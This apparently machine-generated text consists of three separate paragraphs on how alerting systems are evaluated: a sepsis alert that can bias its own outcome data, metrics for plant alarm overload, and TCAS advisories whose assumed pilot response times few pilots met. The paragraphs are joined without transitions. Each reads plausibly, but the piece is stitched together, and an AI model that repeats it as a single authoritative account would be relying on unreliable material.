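An alert can also change the data that people use to judge it. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered cultures and antibiotics, but an alert may prompt those orders, so a false alert could be counted as correct. They found no significant rise in recorded sepsis after the new model replaced the old one, which makes a large effect less likely. Running a model silently for a while, as the Boston hospitals did, avoids the problem but delays any benefit.

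Plants need separate alarm figures for calm periods and upsets, because operators depend on alarms most during an upset. The IChemE Safety Centre recommends tracking the average alarm rate, the peak rate, the share of time in an alarm flood, and the alarms that operators have temporarily hidden. Amazu and colleagues looked for signs of trouble in records that control systems already keep, such as how fast people react and how often they silence alarms. Some of these measures predicted whether participants would handle a fault correctly, so a plant might be able to detect overload before an accident.

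Users can also respond differently than designers assumed. TCAS calculates its advisories assuming that pilots will begin to respond within five seconds and then climb or descend at 1,500 feet a minute. In the Boston data, only about 13% of the responses that Kuchar and Drumm examined met that assumption. Most of the others were in the right direction but slower or weaker, and some pilots moved the opposite way. A threshold that gives an ideal pilot enough time may give many real pilots too little, and only records of actual flights can show how many.
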